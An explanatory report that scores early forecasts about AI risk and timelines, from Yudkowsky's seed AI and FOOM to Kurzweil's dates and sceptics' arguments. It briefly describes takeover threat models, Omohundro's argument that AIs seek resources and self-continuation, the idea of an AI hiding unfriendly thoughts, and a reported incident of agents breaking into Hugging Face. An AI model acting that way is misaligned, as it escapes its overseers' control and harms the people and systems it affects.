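# Early critics and early advocates of AI risk, scored against what happened

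## Who made the claims and how a claim can be scored

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will do harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that machines would eventually learn to improve their own intelligence, and that each improvement would lead to others until people could no longer keep up. A small group of people developed the modern argument between about 1999 and 2009, on mailing lists, on blogs and in papers they often published themselves. Others disagreed with them at the time, for reasons that had little in common. Here, an early advocate is someone who argued before about 2010 that transformative AI was coming and that its risks deserved serious work. An early critic is someone who disputed that AI was coming, that it was dangerous, or that the danger would arise in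 the way the advocates described. Both groups made concrete claims about technology, governments, armies and companies, and many of those claims can now be checked against what happened.

### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) credits the term to Mark Gubrud and contrasts it with "narrow" AI, which may, for example, play chess very well but do nothing else. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It may be fast or slow, and may happen inside one project or across a whole economy.

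Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) in 2000. In a November 1999 mailing-list post, he defined a seed AI as a program that understands and can rewrite its own source code. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can invent nanotechnology. A Friendly AI is one whose goals stay good for people as it grows more capable. Yudkowsky (2002) guessed that general intelligence would take 80% of the effort of building a seed AI, self-improvement 10% and Friendliness the last 10%. FOOM is his word for a takeoff that is very fast and happens inside one project.

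### The people

Yudkowsky mainly claimed that the first seed AI would probably become superintelligent very quickly and could then hold nearly absolute physical power, so everything depended on its goals. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, studied threats to human survival in general and was more careful about probabilities. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes him as holding that a "posthuman" future required current technological trends to continue and superintelligence to be feasible, and that each condition was likely but not certain. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* in April 2000 that the world should restrict dangerous technologies. Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources and keep itself running, so an AI could be dangerous without malice. His argument later became the most influential.

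The inventor Ray Kurzweil doesn't fit neatly in this group. He expected the technology and predicted that human and machine intelligence would merge in the mid-2040s, but he was mostly hopeful about it. Outsiders tended to lump him and Yudkowsky together. The science writer John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 and later admitted, in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that the interview went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a Kurzweil disciple.

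The critics fall into three groups. Some denied that machine intelligence was near, or that it was possible at all. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, separates these claims, classing "Too Far" as an objection about priorities and "Superintelligence is Impossible" as a technical one. He also quotes the closest thing to an official statement from the period. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society for AI researchers, declared itself "overall skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors." The panel doubted the prospect of an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control, which is a weaker position than denying that machines could think.

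Other critics expected machine intelligence but rejected the account of its danger. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought it would matter enormously but expected growth to be spread across many AIs and firms. Ben Goertzel, who founded the conference series on AGI, was trying to build an AGI himself. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), Goertzel argued against the claim that anyone who built an advanced AGI would very probably end the human race by accident. He wrote that the reasoning followed from its premises, but he did not accept the premises. He still thought advanced AGI carried significant risks.

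Some critics shared the advocates' worry but thought they were ignoring politics. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, wanted a public movement to push for government regulation of AI. James Hughes, a director of the World Transhumanist Association, argued in an essay whose abstract appears in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (2008) that secular hopes and fears about technology inherit the biases of older millennial movements, which can lead people to underestimate or overestimate catastrophic risks. In *Problems of Transhumanism* (2010), he also faulted Yudkowsky for dismissing attempts to win over majorities.

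### Why two teams will not do

Sorting these people into believers and doubters and then counting points gives a misleading total, because most of the critics named above agreed with the advocates that AGI would transform society. If it does so within this century, Hanson, Goertzel and Hibbard get credit along with Yudkowsky and Kurzweil. Fisher and Severini point out that the question of whether AGI will transform society comes before the question of whether the change will be good or bad.

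The degree of alarm doesn't separate critics from advocates either. Hibbard (2003) put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1.0, which is as pessimistic as anything the Singularity Institute published. In the same message he wrote that Joy would prohibit AI, the Institute would leave it unregulated, and he would allow it under regulation. Joy and the Institute, both advocates, were therefore at opposite ends, with Hibbard, the critic, between them. Hughes had complained in an essay on transhumanist politics that the extropians, a circle of technological optimists, dismissed catastrophic risks as fixable or worth the reward. Yudkowsky (2002) objected to his calling their outlook a "millennial apocalyptic", but Hughes was partly criticizing them for worrying too little.

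People also moved between camps. Goertzel called the Singularity Institute's main early document "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years," and his praise appears at the front of it. Hibbard's list of his own writings, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, records that one of his papers won an Institute prize in December 2012 and that he became a research associate there the same month. People and camps are therefore too mixed to score as a whole, so verdicts have to apply to individual claims.

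### The texts

Many of the claims come from three bodies of writing. The first is the Singularity Institute's own documents, which begin with a short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), and the nearly book-length work behind it, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) sets out a theory of how a mind might be put together, and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) revises the account of what a Friendly AI should aim at. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) is the most compact restatement. It gives no date for the intelligence explosion and explicitly does not try to predict whether things will go well.

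Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued on public mailing lists from 2003 to 2006. Hibbard (2003) began the exchange on 9 May with *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (SIAI was the Institute's abbreviation), which raised four objections, the leading one about politics. Yudkowsky (2003) replied a few minutes after midnight. He listed six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making, including that there would be no seed AI, no hard takeoff and no "first" AI, and rejected them all. The list shows that their disagreement about government rested on one about technology. Later that month Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation, and Hibbard (2003) drafted one. Hibbard (2005) resumed his criticism in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, and the two argued for the last time in June 2006, over a draft book chapter. Both men usually quoted the other's words before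 replying, so it is usually clear what each was answering.

In November 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky began debating on a blog whether one AI project could suddenly leap ahead of the rest of the world. They debated it again in person in 2011, and Yudkowsky wrote a technical report on the subject in 2013. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a sixty-two-chapter book compiled by MIRI, collects all of this along with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. The book includes minor corrections, so the original posts are better evidence where exact wording matters.

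This report scores claims in the available dated documents from about 1999 to 2009, along with later restatements by the same authors and a few replies up to 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) and *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012) are two of those replies, both published conversations with Muehlhauser, who was then the Institute's director. The cut-off is there because the boom in deep learning, the use of large neural networks that learn from data, is usually dated from 2012, and forecasts made after that had much more evidence to draw on. The report counts both hits and misses, whoever made them.

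### Four verdicts and a test of surprise

A claim is *borne out* if what it described has happened in roughly the form its author gave. It has *failed* if something incompatible has happened, or if the date it gave has passed without the event. It is *mixed* if it has separable parts with different outcomes. It is *undecided* if it depends on something that has not yet occurred, or if there is too little evidence to judge it.

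Many claims from these years are too vague to score with that scheme alone, and for these it helps to compare two forecasters. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective written about fifteen years after the debate, in effect compares how surprised each forecaster's followers would have been by what happened.

The clearest case is Cyc, a project to build an AI by entering a vast number of facts by hand in logical form. Hanson was impressed in 2008 and said that, if knowing a lot was anywhere near as important as Cyc's founder believed, he would expect serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky thought nearly all of Cyc was "bogus". The leading AI systems of later years learned from huge amounts of ordinary text and did not need Cyc. Yudkowsky wins the comparison because this would have surprised someone who believed Hanson more than someone who believed Yudkowsky. He can win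 without Hanson's view being refuted, and one can still say that Cyc's maker had customers and that Cyc might yet succeed.

Ranking two forecasters against each other cannot show that either was any good, since both could have been badly wrong. The ranking also has to allow for confidence. A forecaster who spread his probability across many outcomes should lose less when one of them doesn't happen.

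### What can go wrong

Vague wording is the main obstacle to scoring these claims. Even the meaning of "fast" has shifted. In 2001 Yudkowsky called a takeoff of months or years slow and one of weeks or hours hard. In 2008 he defined a fast takeoff as taking weeks or hours "rather than years or decades". A six-month takeoff is slow by the earlier definition, but the later one doesn't classify it. One reader of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* distinguished the forecaster's skill from the astrologer's, which is to write things that will later look like correct predictions. The reader suggested that if people still argue about how a prediction came out after its time has passed, it may have been astrology.

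A design assumption is also easy to mistake for a forecast. An engineer who designs a toll bridge for ten times the expected traffic isn't wrong if that traffic never comes. Yudkowsky used this comparison himself and listed assumptions that were "conservative" in the engineer's sense. One is that an AI's thinking will be opaque and that it could probably hide unfriendly thoughts if it tried. He offered this as something to design against, so it should earn less credit than a prediction would, even if it looks prescient. The hard takeoff is on the same lists, but it counts as a forecast because he said outright that he also thought it the most likely outcome.

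Hindsight can also affect how forecasters remember their own claims, so a recollection cannot replace a dated text. Yudkowsky later recalled arguing to Hanson that AI systems would generalise across many domains, using the example that humans have no special brain region for designing cars. The retrospective reports that a search of the collected debate did not find this example, though Yudkowsky may have made the argument elsewhere.

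When authors change their minds, it is unclear which version to score. In a 2006 draft chapter, Yudkowsky criticised Hibbard's 2001 proposal for machines that learn to value signs of human happiness. Hibbard (2006) protested that he had since replaced it. Yudkowsky (2006) saw no relevant difference in the replacement but offered a footnote, and conceded that he no longer held the views in *Creating Friendly AI* either. He said critics could fairly quote it as an example of what not to do if they made clear he had moved on. It seems reasonable to score everyone's claims as of their date and to note any that their authors withdrew. Yudkowsky also remarked that people do not expect an email written in thirty minutes to meet the standard of a journal paper, which is a good reason to give a mailing-list post less weight than a publication.

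Selection bias is harder to correct. People still read Yudkowsky and Kurzweil partly because AI became important, and hardly anyone remembers the mailing-list members who confidently predicted something else. Reading whole documents helps, because it shows an author's failures along with the successes. Records like Hibbard's list also help, since his includes opinion pieces that newspapers turned down and a 2012 note titled "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column". But both methods reveal only the mistakes of people who are still known, and miss the people nobody looks up.

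Some of the most important claims are conditional. Yudkowsky told Hibbard in 2003 that programs that had major social effects but could not rapidly improve themselves were "not the kind of AI I worry about." Whether such programs cause harm is therefore weak evidence for or against his central fear. A conditional claim stays undecided until a system meets its condition.

Some claims may also have changed what they described. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 that if the outcome were predetermined, there would be no point in trying to intervene. A warning that people heed can look like a false alarm afterwards. Fisher and Severini argue that believing in a coming transformation creates pressure to get there first, so a forecast of a race may have helped to start one. The Singularity Institute was not a detached observer either, since in 2006 it was asking for money on its website to build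 its own self-improving AI.

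## Forecasts that named a date

A forecast that names a date is easier to score than most, because anyone can check it once the date passes. Yudkowsky's early forecasts had the nearest dates, and they were wrong.

### Nanotechnology by 2010 and superhuman AI by 2020

In 1999 Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. He meant machines that could build things atom by atom, including weapons. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes the essay where he gave his reasons. He wrote that laboratories could already make any DNA sequence and turn it into protein, and that researchers had learned to place single atoms with fine probes. He remembered a graph of the smallest objects people could manipulate, which reached the scale of atoms in about 2035, but he thought recent breakthroughs had put progress ahead of it. K. Eric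 Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, was then predicting it for roughly 2013. Yudkowsky guessed "no later than 2010", and he considered deliberate misuse a virtual certainty.

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed completing a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, so that a smarter-than-human mind would exist before anyone could fight a nanotechnological war. Yudkowsky wrote that 2010 was "not the most likely date" but the probable deadline for getting there first, so missing it doesn't count as a forecasting error. The deadline was based on a forecast of when the nanotechnology for such a war would exist. That forecast failed, because nobody had the technology in 2010 and nobody has it now.

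In 2001, though, he did make a forecast. Garfinkel reports that he expected his team's AI to "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010." The Institute never built anything of the kind, so this forecast failed too, even by its latest date.

Yudkowsky was about twenty when he last revised the nanotechnology essay, and Garfinkel admits that citing it might be unfair. Yudkowsky later disavowed everything he had written before 2003. Garfinkel's impression, from memory and a quick re-reading, is that the retraction is mostly about why Yudkowsky took so long to see that AI itself could be the danger, and that it doesn't discuss the missed dates. By 2008 Yudkowsky had stopped giving dates and held that nobody knew even the decade in which AGI would arrive, but he was still confident about how the takeoff would go.

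### What the Institute built

The 1999 plan relied on two inventions, an AI architecture called Aicore and a programming language called Flare. Volunteers around the world would develop Aicore as open-source software, as they had developed Linux, and an industry would grow up around it. Yudkowsky added a note after the Institute's founding in July 2000 that called much of the document obsolete and said a private team would design the seed AI instead. He thought the job might take fewer resources than he had supposed.

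Work on Flare continued for a while after the original plan ended. In 2001 its developers wrote that they expected it to handle problems that "cannot realistically be solved in any other language". Programmers never adopted it, and the AI systems that eventually succeeded did not draw on it.

"Levels of Organization" was the more serious work. It divides a mind into five levels (code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation), each built from the one below, and a designer would have to understand all of them and how they fit together. By 2005 Yudkowsky was describing a successor theory that he considered much deeper to people who might want to program it. He said it could save time and might let the project manage with fewer people, provided they were brilliant. No AI came of the successor theory either. Garfinkel, who had not properly read the paper, judged that the technical work of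 these years had been of little clear use to AI development. The 2005 text came after the work Yudkowsky disavowed, so he was still confident in his own design after he had stopped defending the early writings.

One part of the abandoned plan has held up very well. Yudkowsky argued that source code was the natural domain of AI, because people have no built-in sense for code as they do for vision. He proposed selling AI as an unobtrusive tool that would help programmers find bugs and make software cheaper to write, and he expected that to pay for an industry. AI coding tools did become a large business in the 2020s. He deserves only modest credit, because he gave no separate date for this and soon decided that the industry might be unnecessary, but his guess about AI's commercial use was better than most people's in 1999.

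### Vinge, Bostrom, Legg and Hibbard

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, did more than anyone else to popularise the word "Singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge (1993) wrote in the abstract of an essay that people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years, or by 2023. He also said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010) repeated that window in *The Technological Singularity* and said he still believed it.

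Nobody had a superhuman intelligence in 2023, but Vinge predicted only that the means to create one would exist by then. If someone builds one soon by enlarging the systems of 2023, a defender could say he was right. The 2005–2030 window is undecided, and people may still disagree when it closes about whether the event has happened. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that OpenAI's chief executive thinks it has. An expert disagreed, saying that a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did not prove it.

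Bostrom's 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* set out a case for superhuman AI in the first third of the twenty-first century, based on estimates of the brain's processing power and the growth of computer hardware. He later added that, all things considered, he thought it less than 50% likely by 2033, so the abstract alone makes his forecast look bolder than it was. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave about 2028 as his central estimate for human-level AI. Both forecasts are still open.

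The critic Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, thought real machine intelligence was decades away and that the Singularity would come years or decades after the first intelligent machines. His reason was what he called the grounding problem. A machine can't reason intelligently about horses, he wrote, unless the word "horse" is connected to the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses. He saw no research at the time making real progress on this, and thought solving it would take much faster computers.

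Twenty-three years later, Hibbard's forecast looks right about the timing and the hardware but mostly wrong about grounding. Nothing that most people would call real machine intelligence appeared in the first fifteen years, and the systems that later made it seem plausible ran on vastly more computing power. But language models learned to write sensibly about horses, and to reason about much else, from text alone, before their developers gave them images or sound.

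### Kurzweil's dates and how volunteers rated them

Kurzweil made far more predictions with dates than anyone else in this group. In his 1989 book he said that in the first half of the twenty-first century a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He recalls in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's essay titled 'Why I think I will win'* that he narrowed the date to 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) popularized 2045 as the date of the Singularity, when people would merge with their machines.

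Kurzweil has not moved either date, 2029 or 2045. When the AI critic Gary Marcus thought he was sliding towards 2032, Kurzweil wrote to correct him (Marcus, 2024, *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil*). He still expected that by 2029 an AI could do any cognitive task an educated person can, though matching the best poets might take longer. What he predicts for 2045 has changed more. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as promising a billionfold increase in human intelligence by then. In September 2026, the figure was as much as a millionfold, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

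The 1999 book also contained long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019, and Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, organised volunteers to rate them. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes the ratings for the 2009 list, in which nine volunteers assessed 172 separate statements. Each volunteer rated at least ten statements in a random order, and one rated all 172. They counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. Of their 531 ratings, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" (27% and 15% respectively) and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". The volunteers couldn't classify the rest.

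A second group of volunteers, on the website Youtopia, was harsher. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports that together they rated 30% of the predictions true and 57% false, though their assessment was neither blinded nor randomised. Kurzweil himself counted 127 of 147 predictions as right, or 86%, and in another count, 102 of 108.

Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, who produced 3,078 ratings. About 24% of the ratings were true or weakly true, and half were flatly false. The volunteers unanimously rejected five predictions, all about virtual reality and three-dimensional phone calls. They gave their highest marks to the prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue, followed by the prediction that privacy would remain a political problem despite nearly unbreakable encryption.

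These percentages don't measure skill directly. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong told the volunteers to ignore how specific or trivial a prediction was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would have counted as a hit. Kurzweil's predictions were more daring than that, and Armstrong and his colleagues thought 42% was impressive because many of them were specific enough to fail on a detail. They were more worried by how Kurzweil scored himself, since someone who gives himself 86% when others give him 42% isn't learning much from his misses.

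Armstrong and colleagues also examined the reasoning behind the dates. Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns" puts biological evolution, technology and computing on a single accelerating curve. They concluded that this curve would not have survived plausible changes to history, such as an extra meteor impact or a worse Black Death. They judged that the exponential growth of computing power, considered alone, would have survived, because it had already continued through several changes of hardware and it's hard to think of a small accident that would have stopped it. Kurzweil's AI dates depend only on this narrower trend, so they can be reasonable even if the broader law is wrong.

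### The bet with Kapor

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil $20,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under the terms in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, explains the rules of a bet on whether a computer will pass the test by the end of 2029. Each of three judges holds a two-hour text conversation with each of four candidates, one computer and three people. The candidates may lie about their histories. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. A committee of three runs the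 contest, with one member for each side and a third whom those two choose.

This is much harder than the contests that have produced headlines. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman got credit for passing a Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil tried the chatbot, found it lacking, published the transcript and said he expected a long run of dubious claims. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, finds that people still disagree about whether language models have passed and whether passing would show that they think.

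As of December 2026, Kurzweil's bet that an AI will pass the Turing test before 2030 is still open. Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus about it in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and in October 2025 they gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance. Part of the remaining doubt is whether anyone will enter a machine that pretends to be a person for two hours at a time and hides how much more it knows than a person would.

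### Wrong date, wrong route, wrong direction

Wrong forecasts shouldn't all be penalized equally. A forecaster may be right about what is coming but wrong about when it will arrive or how people will build it. The worst error is getting the direction wrong, because the world then moves away from the forecast and waiting longer wouldn't help.

Many of Kurzweil's misses were about dates. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* noted in 2020 that several of Kurzweil's software predictions, including live captions in glasses and translation apps good enough for ordinary conversation, had come true only in the previous few years. The same reader thought Kurzweil had done much better on software than on biology or hardware, where he had expected carbon nanotube chips.

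His route to human-level AI was wrong, or at least nobody has needed it. In arguing for his side of the bet, he said that engineers would learn the brain's methods by scanning it, perhaps with devices the size of blood cells that would travel through the capillaries within 20 to 25 years. He expected an AI to master basic language this way and then read everything people had written. Language models instead learned language directly from text. His hardware forecast held up better. He estimated the brain's capacity at 20 million billion operations a second and expected ordinary silicon to reach that before 2020, and the fastest supercomputers did so years before that date.

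Yudkowsky's early work got both the date and the method wrong. In 1999 he insisted that nobody would create a mind by running "a few simple reductive principles" on powerful computers, or by adding a large store of knowledge to them. He said it would take an enormous amount of brilliant, original design. The approach that worked, general learning methods applied to huge amounts of text on a great deal of hardware, was fairly close to the one he ruled out. The error about method is more damaging than the error about dates, because moving 2010 to 2030 would fix his timetable but not his plan to build AI with Flare, a new programming language.

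He also got the direction wrong on two forecasts. He expected nanotechnology to be close behind AI or ahead of it, but AI has since advanced enormously while atom-by-atom manufacturing has barely progressed. When he revised his plan in 2000, he lowered his estimate of the resources AI would need, and the actual requirement then rose for a quarter of a century.

Kapor made a comparable mistake, whoever wins the bet. He argued that most human knowledge is tacit and never gets into books, so a machine that had scanned a library would be at best an "idiot savant" that a judge would easily spot. Learning from text has taken AI much further than his argument allowed, and each new generation of models has made the argument look weaker, though judges may still spot the machine in 2029.

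### Whether the later dates did better

Legg's forecast of AI by 2028 and Kurzweil's forecast of AI by 2029 look better so far than Yudkowsky's forecast of AI by 2010, partly because their dates haven't arrived. As of December 2026, only forecasts with earlier dates can have failed by running out of time.

A forecast of a very late date can still be a mistake if it makes its author complacent. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Singularity Is Far*, after reading Kurzweil's 2005 book, that superintelligent AI was possible "a century hence" but less likely than people commonly supposed. In a 2009 podcast with Yudkowsky, he said that, for all he knew, superhuman AI could plausibly be thousands of years away. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson accepts that this was a mistake. He had thought he was expressing pure uncertainty, but he had put the burden of proof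 only on people who expected a dramatic change. In his defence, he points out that Yudkowsky expected somebody to discover a revolutionary key to AI and didn't foresee how much enlarging neural networks would achieve.

People who believed Aaronson in 2009 would have found the 2020s much more surprising than people who believed Kurzweil, so Kurzweil does far better by that measure. People who believed Yudkowsky in 2001 would have been surprised earlier, in 2010 and again in 2020, when what he predicted didn't happen. Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, commented under Aaronson's post that he found some of Kurzweil's predictions wildly optimistic and thinly argued. But Kurzweil had a better record than he did, so he trusted Kurzweil's predictions more than his own. He hadn't resolved the conflict but was leaning towards Kurzweil.

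The forecasters who look best today named dates between the late 2020s and the 2030s, or said only "decades" in the early 2000s. The group includes Hibbard, an early critic, and Bostrom and Legg, both early advocates, so neither side has the better record on dates. Most of them considered how much computing power a mind would need, which seems to have been a better guide than a theory of how the mind works. But the group is small, and people remember it partly because its dates turned out to be interesting.

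The earliest date is Legg's, 2028. Kurzweil and Kapor's bet runs to the end of 2029, Vinge's forecast range ends in 2030, and Bostrom's ends in 2033. Kurzweil predicted the Singularity for 2045. People will probably disagree about whether most of these events have happened, and only the bet has a committee to decide.

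## Arguments that machine intelligence was remote or impossible

Many scientists and engineers who read Kurzweil doubted his prediction of machine intelligence itself, not just its timing. Some thought computers would not match people for centuries, if ever. Others accepted that machines would gain every ability Kurzweil predicted but denied that they could understand anything or be conscious. A few thought the subject was a distraction. Later events can test only some of these claims, and the claims about ability have proved the least accurate.

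### Software that would not keep up

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, gave the most detailed argument about machines' ability in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). He attacked a set of beliefs that he called "cybernetic totalism". The most dramatic was that computers would soon become the "ultra-intelligent masters of physical matter and life", perhaps around 2020. He accepted that hardware was improving exponentially but denied that software would keep up. He thought a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years.

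He wrote that programs were brittle, meaning a small fault could break them, and that they got harder to maintain as they grew. Ten years earlier his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files for searching, and his new, much faster laptop took all night. Part of the reason was mathematical, since doubling the size of a problem usually far more than doubles the work of solving it, so a faster machine can still take longer when the problem has grown.

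Lanier considered something close to what later worked. He supposed that someone might run a neural network on Linux and let it grow with Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power at a given price) until it had a moment of insight and rewrote its own operating system. He objected that in every known case, a part of a system that can change fast can't change very much. Germs, for example, adapt quickly to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He concluded that computers would not become "semi-autonomous, superintelligent, virtuoso engineers" if the next half century of software resembled the last.

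Halfway through that period, Lanier's claim that software would not keep up has failed. Neural networks grew enormously, and as of December 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Whether any machine will be superintelligent is still open. Lanier was thinking of code that people write line by line, whereas a trained network gets most of its behaviour from data. He did allow for "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", and deep learning may count as one.

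In 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special issue, *The Singularity*. In it, the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that he saw no reason at all to believe in a coming singularity. He compared it with the domed cities and jet packs predicted in his childhood, and added that processing power was not "pixie dust". The remark about processing power has a mixed record. Modern systems also needed huge amounts of text and good methods for learning from it, but more processing power took those methods much further than nearly anyone in 2008 expected.

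Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, doubted in the same issue that the singularity would come in the next couple of centuries. Gordon Moore, the namesake of Moore's law, didn't expect it for a long time either, and admitted he didn't know why he felt that way. Both thought it was remote rather than impossible. Neither forecast has failed yet, but AI progress in the 2020s would have surprised anyone who believed them.

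### Whether anyone had to understand the brain

Kurzweil expected engineers to learn the brain's methods by scanning it, and many of his critics attacked this idea. For *The Consciousness Conundrum*, Horgan (2008) interviewed neuroscientists who thought it naive. Eric Kandel, who won a Nobel Prize for work on memory, told him that nobody had "the foggiest notion" how a brain makes a conscious mind. Horgan accepted the forecast, which proved correct, that supercomputers would pass 10 quadrillion operations a second within a decade. Some enthusiasts took that speed to be the brain's capacity, but Horgan denied that reaching it would let people merge with computers or upload their minds any time soon.

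Glenn Zorpette made a similar argument in *Waiting for the Rapture*, his introduction to the IEEE Spectrum issue. He thought a conscious machine was "a matter of time", but that expecting one in 25 years grossly overestimated the speed of technical progress.

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a more careful argument for this doubt in MIT Technology Review. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in scientific detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or build something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration in science, but Allen and Greaves expected the brain's complexity to slow progress instead. *Existential risk from AI*, a page of reading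 notes, quotes their conclusion that a singularity might one day occur but would be "a very long time coming".

The 2045 deadline is still far off, so their conclusion is undecided. But most of their argument was about understanding the brain, and AI has come a long way without that understanding. Developers don't fully understand the networks they build, either. Aaronson wrote in 2023 that nobody could explain deep learning well enough to predict which abilities would appear at which network size.

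In an October reply, *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) objected that people can model systems they don't understand, and that scanning technology would let them do this with the brain. He was half right, since a great deal of progress turned out to require neither understanding nor scanning.

*The Singularity, AI and IEEE* (2008), a blog post about the special issue, borrowed a different argument from Eric Baum, a physicist turned computer scientist. He argued that evolution had packed an enormous amount of information into the brain, and that AI would somehow have to replicate the process. The blogger found a crude estimate of the computation involved discouraging and doubted that a machine would pass a strong Turing test in his lifetime. Language models later took a shortcut that the estimate left out, learning from text written by people whose brains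 had already evolved.

### The examples the sceptics chose

Sceptics sometimes named specific things that computers couldn't do, and these claims are easier to score. Horgan reported that even Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, regarded computers as idiot savants without a toddler's common sense. They couldn't tell cats from dogs unless somebody "explicitly and painstakingly programmed" them to. This was fair in 2008, but within a few years neural networks were learning to do it from labelled photographs. Horgan dropped the sentence when he updated the article for Scientific American in 2016 as *The Singularity and the Neural Code*.

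Allen's example was that an AI could not work out that a tightrope walker must have good balance. In *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, a 2011 discussion, one reader suspected that human-level AI would not be far off by the time an AI could do this. Language models have been making inferences of this kind for years. Whether the reader was right that human-level AI would be close by then depends on what counts as human-level.

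The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed a harder test in the IEEE issue. A machine would have to describe a picture concisely, including the objects, where they are and what is causing what. They wrote that no program came close and that image understanding was one of the great unsolved problems of AI. Today's models can usually do it. But Koch and Tononi meant it as a test for consciousness, and their own theory makes consciousness depend on how tightly a system's parts work together as a whole. A good description doesn't reveal that, so the models' success may only mean that the test was poor.

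The roboticist Rodney Brooks was the most careful of the group. He thought that people are machines and that artificial general intelligence was possible, but that it would arrive gradually and probably not before 2030. He said it would need the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought developing these abilities might take 10 years or 100. Machines now far exceed a four-year-old's language ability, but robots' manual dexterity has improved much more slowly. It is not yet 2030, and Brooks's range of 10 to 100 years was so wide that it was unlikely to be wrong.

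The physicist Mark Srednicki wrote in a comment under Aaronson's 2023 post that he had seen nothing to suggest that even human-level AI was close. His benchmark was an AI that could find the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem, which describes roughly how often prime numbers occur, given only the elementary facts the proof needs. He pointed out that ChatGPT hadn't yet learned to multiply.

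### Mathematics and easy questions in 2026

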